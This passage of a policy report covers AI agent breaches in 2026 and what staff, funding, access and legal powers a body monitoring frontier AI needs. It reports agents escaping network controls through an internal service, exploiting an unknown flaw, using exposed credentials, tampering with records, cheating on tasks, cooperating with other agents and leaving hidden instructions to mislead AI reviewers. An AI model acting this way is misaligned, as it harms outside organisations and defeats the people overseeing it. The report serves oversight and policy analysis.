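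Disclosure by one company also helped others discover their own incidents. OpenAI could compare its findings with the attack described in Hugging Face's post, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records. Both companies would probably have discovered their incidents later if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack.

### Open doors and broken barriers

These incidents don't all show the same weakness. Claude reached the internet through a connection that was already open. Its breaches show what the models did when nothing blocked them, but they are weak evidence of whether good containment would have held. A developer can easily catch an open connection like this by having a program try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each run.

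That check would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got round them through the internal software service. Agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw. This is much stronger evidence that current models can defeat a working barrier, but OpenAI had made it easier for the agents by letting many tests share one service and by restarting the tests days after agents had taken control of the service.

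In May, OpenAI deliberately gave some agents limited internet access, and the agents used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

### How self-directed were the agents?

Some observers think the software was pursuing its assignment too hard. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who concluded that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. The article also suggests that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988, since both were experiments that escaped the lab. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach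 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Considerable evidence supports this reading. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, given many of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards. Its review also found that training had rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the tendency to break into unauthorised systems fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products.

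METR's later evidence is nevertheless evidence that the agents knew they were cheating. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and agents often wrote that their actions were outside those limits. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulation. Such restraint was rare, but it shows that the agents could recognise the limits and sometimes keep to them.

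Many agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together using an official tool, but nobody had told these agents to cooperate here.

No person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. To that extent the agents directed themselves, but neither report shows that they had an aim beyond passing the test and helping others to pass. Unlike the Morris worm, which followed fixed instructions, these agents changed their methods when blocked. OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. A system can be dangerous in this way without having a goal of its own, so a monitor has to look for unauthorised methods even when the goal is harmless.

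### The cases nobody has found

The table can't show what share of breaches monitoring catches, because an undiscovered breach has no row. It also makes detection look faster than it is, because recent breaches appear only if they were found quickly. If an agent broke into a company in August and nobody notices for a year, the case will be missing from any list made in 2026, while a breach that someone caught in two days will be on it.

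The table is also no basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic found its breaches because it went through 141,006 runs, and a developer that searched less thoroughly would have fewer to report. Even that review covered only evaluations, so it gives no information about agents in ordinary internal use. The burst of disclosures between July and September may reflect more searching as much as more misconduct.

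The table lists only breaches of outside organisations, so it also leaves out many known incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. Consistent logs would make the companies' figures easier to compare if each company also published how many runs it had searched.

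## What staff, money and facilities does a monitoring body need?

A body that tests new models, investigates incidents and looks for early signs of trouble needs permanent staff from several professions, and equipment that an ordinary research office doesn't have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying just one incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

### The people

Machine-learning engineers build the software that lets a model use tools, and they keep hundreds of long runs going. They also do much of the elicitation, so a body with too few engineers will tend to underestimate what models can do. Security specialists build simulated networks and judge whether an attack would have worked on a real one. Biologists and chemists do similar work for weapons risks, because a plan for laboratory work can look sound on paper but fail when someone tries it. In a job advertisement, the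 AI Security Institute (2026) describes a chemistry and biology team that assesses models' scientific research abilities and potential for misuse.

Statisticians work out how many runs a test needs and whether the runs are independent. Investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and intelligence analysts piece together weak signs from many sources. Bollinger and colleagues point out that these signs call for different specialists. Network traffic needs signals intelligence analysts, odd bills for computing power need financial investigators, and a ministry's purchasing records are best read by people who study institutions. They found no institution that combines these skills to look for loss of control, and neither open-source investigators nor AI safety researchers are trained to combine them. A new body would have to do much of that training itself.

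The body also needs staff on duty at all hours if it is to give warning in time. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain wide access to Hugging Face's machines, and an office that closes at 6 p.m. on Friday and opens at 9 a.m. on Monday is empty for 63 hours.

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A person who works 37.5 hours a week for 44 weeks, after leave, sickness and training, works 1,650 hours, so each desk needs 5.3 people. Two desks, one for an analyst and one for an engineer, need 11 people. A body that only tests models before release doesn't need round-the-clock staffing, and one that receives few urgent alarms might manage with staff on call.

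The British government expects serious incidents involving AI agents to unfold faster than existing emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The government's 2026 Budget included £40m for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

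### Computers and secure rooms

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. These are useful for running models with published weights and the institute's own monitoring software. A closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so an assessor also needs the developer to provide enough capacity for many runs at once.

A monitoring body needs a closed network for testing agents, since some of AISI's agents used live internet access against real people in July 2026. Before a test, the body can copy the tools the agents would otherwise download, and a selection of web pages, onto this network. This takes longer to prepare than live access, and an agent that notices how much of the internet is missing may conclude that it is being tested.

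The body also holds material worth stealing. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US standards agency NIST, states that developers often give government testers models with weakened or removed safeguards. A thief could do more with one of these models than with the public version. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says AI agents might also try to steal model weights or research secrets to improve their own abilities. It wants government and industry to agree on standards for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

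One precaution is to limit who sees what. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a company could show its most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another precaution is to vet staff, but people new to the country can wait years to become eligible. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the UK's standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level at least ten. Not every job requires vetting, but the residence rule can keep the most secret material from the person best able to interpret it.

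### What existing bodies have

The US body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV puts its budget at about $10m a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The body began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

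| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Remit | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff; total not found | £66m (about $89m) | Tests frontier models; researches serious risks and safeguards | Not a regulator |
| CAISSI (US) | Not found | About $10m | Tests models for national security risks; main government contact for AI companies | Tests under agreements with developers |
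| EU AI Office | Not found | Not found | Oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Enforcement powers under the Act |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Not found | Not found | Studies methods for evaluating AI safety | Not found |
| METR (US nonprofit) | Not found | Not found | Assesses the autonomy and risks of frontier models | None; companies decide what it may see |

The dollar figure for AISI uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that rate, the US budget is closer to a ninth of the British one. Because so many figures are missing, only these two bodies' budgets can be compared.

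AISI's budget is about to grow. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, enough for about three and a half years at £66m a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120m but doesn't state a period. The addition would raise the annual budget by about 60% if AISI spent it over three years, or nearly triple one year's budget if AISI spent it all in that year.

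The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the US body at least 184 staff and $84m a year, which is close to AISI's present budget. The $84m works out at about $457,000 per person, but it has to cover computing and buildings as well as pay. The think tank considers the body's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the body to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place its own staff inside AI companies.

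### The cost of one evaluation

Suppose a body wants to know how often three models take unauthorised action during day-long tasks. It tries two wordings of the instructions, each with the developer's safeguards on and off, which makes 12 combinations of model and setting. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of *n* independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

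With 400 runs for each combination, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points, so the 12 combinations need 4,800 runs. All prices below are assumptions. The assumed price for using the models is between the median costs of GPT-6.2 Astra ($168) and GPT-6 Astra ($429) on Zero Energy.

| Item | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Use of the models, 4,800 runs | $300 a run | $1,440,000 |
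| Computers for the simulated network, 4,800 runs | $100 a run | $480,000 |
| People reading a tenth of the records, two hours each | $100 an hour | $96,000 |
| Six people building the test for five months | $250,000 a year each, with overheads | $625,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,641,000** |

This single evaluation would cost about 3% of AISI's annual budget and 26% of CAISSI's. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs and raises the total to about $8.7m, or 87% of CAISSI's budget. If runs of the same scenario tend to produce similar results, the body also has to write more scenarios, which makes the test more expensive to build.

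Time is just as limited. At 100 simultaneous runs, the 4,800 runs would take 48 days. Apollo Research had three days to assess GPT-6 Astra, and finishing the runs in that time would require 1,600 at once.

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Yet at the assumed prices, its whole annual budget would pay for fewer than four evaluations like the one above. Its tests must have been much smaller or cheaper, or other organisations must have paid part of the cost. Experts from across the US government take part in some of the tests.

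### Pay, independence and pace

The *Expression of Interest* for the AI Security Institute (AISI) red team, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses, advertises salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. This is generous for public research in Britain. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, advertised a job in its offensive security unit in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. But unlike an AI company, a government department can't add shares to a salary. AISI's other attractions include early access to unreleased models and freedom from product deadlines, which probably appeal most to people who already care about the work.

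Assessors and AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and some of its research leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have worked at a company know where it keeps its evidence and which of its claims need checking. The danger is greater when staff move from assessors to companies, because assessors who hope to work for a company have a reason to be lenient with it.

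Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. A one-year ban would reduce the temptation, but some good candidates wouldn't take a job that limited their next one. A narrower rule could let people join freely but bar them from assessing a former employer.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem first-hand, but their organisations would also gain business if audits became routine.

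Help in kind can create the same dependence as cash. In the cost example, free use of the models would cut the bill by more than half, but the assessor would then need the companies' goodwill for its next test. The British government is putting £100m into its planned AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury expects up to £200m more in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so its conflict of interest is limited. A body that relied on the same kind of support to judge those companies' models would have a much more serious conflict.

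Bollinger and colleagues think the most valuable single change would be sustained funding from outside the industry, and that philanthropists could provide it now. However, donors can lose interest, and some made their money in AI. Tax funding is steadier but leaves the body dependent on ministers. Another option is a compulsory levy on developers. The industry would still pay, but if the law set the amount, no company could withhold its share in response to an unfavourable report.

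More money does little to help a monitoring body keep up with new models. AISI took five months to build one test, Zero Energy, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, two new models come out in the time it takes to build one test. Shared tools help, and AISI publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, so that others can build on it. Brundage and colleagues would also limit the demands on experts' time. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at intervals and after a major release or incident, and leave fast-changing details to automatic checks. They would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

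### Using AI to assess AI

Nearly six full-time staff would need a year to read all 4,800 records in the cost example, at two hours each. An AI system could read them in far less time, so assessors already delegate much of their reading to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. They also suggest an AI system could summarise material too secret for a company to hand over.

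The AI reader may share the faults of the model it assesses. Two models trained on similar data may both treat a dubious shortcut as normal, in which case the reader will fail to report it. A record can also contain text meant to mislead the reader, such as the hidden instructions an agent left for other AI systems in AISI's July test.

Using two readers from different developers is an obvious safeguard, and comparing their results gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that reader A finds 60 failures, reader B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. B has found two-thirds of A's failures. If the readers err independently, B has also found two-thirds of all failures, so the total is

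60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together they have found 70, which leaves about five. But suppose there are 30 more failures of a kind that neither reader recognises. The two lists would be the same, and the estimate would stay at 75 when the true number is at least 100. The method therefore gives too low an estimate in the case that matters most, when both readers miss the same kind of failure.

People can find such a gap by reading some of the records that both systems passed. If the 30 failures are in different runs, a random sample of 480 passed records has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would cost $96,000 at the prices above, a small part of the total. The readers still have to recognise the failure, and earlier evidence on tired reviewers suggests that they should work in short sessions.

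Confidentiality limits which AI models an assessor can use to read a developer's records. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to want its internal records sent to a model on Anthropic's computers. The assessor can run a model with published weights on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, but that model may be weaker than the one under test. Or it can use the developer's own model, as METR largely did with the Hugging Face records, but this carries a higher risk that the model reading the records has the same faults as the model under test.

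### One body or several

The Institute for Progress wants the US body to be the government's hub for AI expertise. The body would test models and pass its findings to the agencies responsible for disease control, cyber defence and finance, which would manage the risks in their own fields. This makes good use of scarce specialists, since one team of biologists and one secure building can serve every test. It also gives urgent warnings a known route to the top of government.

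The drawback of a single body is that one set of politicians controls it. In October 2026, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the body. The move might provide the direct line that the Institute for Progress recommends, but it would also take senior people out of a small organisation and put them closer to politicians who have a stake in its findings. The institute itself argues that managing rapid AI progress requires an authority that other governments, both parties and the public trust.

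Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor with a federated design, independent of any one country's jurisdiction so that no single government could shut it down. Its staff would gather public evidence and work with AI companies, and government institutes would link it to closed data. Bollinger and colleagues accept that the monitor couldn't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone, so it would still need the institutes' cooperation to give a fast warning.

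That cooperation can fail. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from British testers until US testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain has since worked with the White House to keep its early access. The episode supports having more than one body, since without a second one it's possible that nobody outside the US government would have examined those models before release. It also shows that in any federation, the country where the developers are based can make the others wait.

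Government testing institutes from several countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, already belong to an international network. The Institute for Progress wants national institutes to also work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technology for checking that countries keep their agreements. Cooperation could also save money. If five institutes each built the test in the cost example, they would spend about $3.1m in total, compared with $625,000 if they shared one.

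Institutes that share a simulated network would also share its mistakes. If five institutes had used the same copy of Zero Energy, its setup error would have distorted all their results. Institutes could reduce this risk by sharing the expensive simulated network but writing their own tasks, checking their own setups and scoring their own runs.

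## What access and legal powers does it need?

Good staff and a secure building are of limited use if the company being assessed decides what the assessors may see. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI chose which dates outside researchers could examine. A monitoring body can answer only the questions its access allows, and without legal powers it may not get that access when a company would rather refuse.

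### Levels of access

| Access | What an assessor can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | What a customer can do with the product, and how it behaves behind its filters | Anything the company uses but hasn't released |
| Unreleased models, with filters off and the chain of thought visible | What the strongest model can do before outsiders have it | What the model has done in ordinary work |
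| Internal logs | What models have done inside the company, and whether anyone noticed | Why they did it |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether the model had already seen a test, and how fast models are improving | How managers use this information |
| Staff interviews | Who makes decisions, and which worries nobody has written down | Whether the company chose the people and topics fairly |
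| Embedded evaluators | Whether the other evidence is complete, and what has changed since last week | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Testing a public product can't show whether a company controls the agents its own staff use. METR studied this question between March and June 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

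Logs and training records complement each other. After the attack on Hugging Face, an assessor with only the logs would have seen agents cheating but had to guess that training had rewarded them for it.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within an AI company with access close to that of an employee. An evaluator in the office can hear about unexpected problems and follow them up, including a failed test that a visiting assessor, who receives only the documents they request, might not know to ask about.

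In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees this kind of access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrow reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them.

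### The right to publish

Access helps the public only if the assessor can report what it finds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know how many critical reviews it has blocked.

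Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five of 1,000 models is dangerous. Outside assessors review half the models, catch 70% of the dangerous ones and never flag a safe one. If they can publish freely, the public gets 70 warnings. If developers block every critical review, the public can't distinguish those 70 models from the 500 that nobody reviewed. Of these 570 models, 170 are dangerous, or about 30%. A reader who finds no review of a model will therefore put its risk at 30%, compared with 20% for all models, even when an assessor has already found it dangerous.

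The six METR employees embedded at Anthropic can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

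### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much an assessor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

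- AAL-1 matched the best existing practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but auditors don't yet have the technical methods or the organisation for it.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect their conclusions. It is also not yet feasible.

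No auditor can currently offer the highest level of assurance, however good its relationship with the company. If a developer kept a second set of training records, or ran a model on computers it hadn't mentioned, an auditor at AAL-2 might not find out. The researchers therefore want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund work on ways to detect such deception.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

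METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the clearest example of both the value and the limits of voluntary access. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development, which is the main sign that development is outpacing oversight. Outsiders can't measure this well because the newest models and the records of how staff built them are inside the company.

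The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with 18 for the outside study of the Hugging Face attack. The project began before Anthropic's embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it.

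According to METR's report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw internal surveys, staff numbers, benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews, whose agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

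METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Press accounts give different ranges for this estimate, partly because METR's report contains several figures that measure different things:

| Speed relative to the earlier period | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | METR's overall judgement, based on public and private evidence |
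| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The index result under other reasonable methods of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The index result when METR included other developers' models |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor comparison.

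METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was told that AI still mostly assists the company's researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

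Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, if AI speeds up half the steps in a project 12-fold and the other half take as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

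The index may exaggerate progress on messier work because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

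Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI of less than twofold, but didn't reveal how close to twofold it was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold.

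The difference matters because developers tie safeguards to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

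### What readers have to trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

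Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risk. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

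Readers therefore have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate data and didn't leave out anything that would have changed the result. They also have to trust METR's interpretation. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and METR's own team disagreed about some of them. METR could have made an honest mistake, and no other research group can check the same evidence.

Unreleased models make this even harder, because independent researchers can test only the released ones, which lets them check part of the trend but not the part that best supports the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that, from the released models alone, one could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a jump with Mythos. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9.

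The assessment seems closest to AAL-2 by Brundage and colleagues' criteria. METR saw a lot of private information about Anthropic's research as a whole, but the company's staff collected much of the data and decided what was too sensitive to share. METR could not have ruled out deliberate deception, though nothing it published suggests there was any.

### When access depends on goodwill

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI tests foreign models before release under voluntary agreements. These agreements guarantee little. In September 2026, the United States reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers. AISI wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model.

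In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. By 1 December, AISI had published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with the safeguards off, so at least OpenAI was cooperating by then.

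The delay may have been short, but AISI had no legal power to prevent it. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would put pressure on a company that wanted British customers, but much less on one still using the model only in its American offices. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

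### What the law requires

Legislators can require companies to report what they know, or let officials investigate for themselves. The EU's AI Act does both for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model and its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

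California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on reports from companies:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the fullest duties apply above $500m in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What they report | Serious incidents and the measures taken in response | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Safety incidents |
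| How fast | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
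| Internal deployment | Unclear for a model that never reaches the market | Covered, with summaries normally due every three months | Builds on California's approach |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California's law deals with internal deployment most directly, but its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

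A developer might conclude that it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented breakout of 2026. The attack injured nobody. Some agents tampered with records during a test of their hacking skills, but lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to elicit deception or whether the agents' behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. A better rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt.

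The deadlines also start only when the company discovers or identifies an incident. Anthropic's models breached organisations in April, but the company didn't find out until late July. Even under a three-day deadline, no report would have been due for about three months. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to keep logs and search them.

Employees can sometimes disclose information that their company leaves out of its reports. California protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This protection helps most when the evidence is a conversation or an ignored warning that would never appear in a quarterly summary.

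SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that excluded its auditor from an important project would break its pledge but not the law.

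### Secrecy, cost and independence

The most serious objection to deep access is that the secrets it exposes might leak. McCandlish's argument is reasonable against publication, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help every competitor. It is weaker against showing the evidence to a few more people under strict rules. If 500 employees already know a secret, telling six evaluators increases the number of people who could leak it by about 1%.

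Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either route would let someone outside METR and Anthropic check METR's reasoning without giving it to competitors. The risk of a leak would grow with the number of readers, and a government holding the secrets of every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

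Access requires staff time from the company as well as a budget for the assessor. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. They met METR's team often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. This is a small burden for a company of Anthropic's size, and California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with large revenues.

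A small team might also give the public too much confidence. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

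Krell is right that six people can't certify a whole company as safe. But METR's study of Anthropic used fewer than half as many and still gave the public a much better answer to one important question. A small team is most useful when it chooses a few such questions and states what it hasn't examined. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Outsiders can't repeat an analysis when its main evidence is secret, so the expertise of those who saw the evidence matters even more.

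Assessors may also come to see things as the industry does. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that large technology companies would capture their regulators, according to the Society for Computers and Law. Assessors face the same risk when the company they assess chooses them and can end the arrangement. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, so Anthropic had a strong reason to want a reassuring report.

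METR's record so far counts against the suspicion. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access. But another company might respond to such a finding by choosing a different assessor.

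Brundage and colleagues would make that harder with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could take away the accreditation of auditors who did poor work, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The industry might try to influence this body too, since the body would need the same scarce experts. But it wouldn't depend on an invitation from any one developer, and a law could require developers to use only auditors it had approved.

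## What happens when monitoring raises an alarm?

An assessor who finds something alarming can usually only report it. The developer then decides what to do, mostly under rules it wrote and can change.

### Who sets the threshold

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are broadly similar. Each company chooses capability levels, tests its models against them and names the people who decide whether a model has reached one. Mengesha found that the policies also contained firm promises to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Each developer therefore writes its own rules, decides when they apply and enforces them.

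In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. The race is usually close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

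### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

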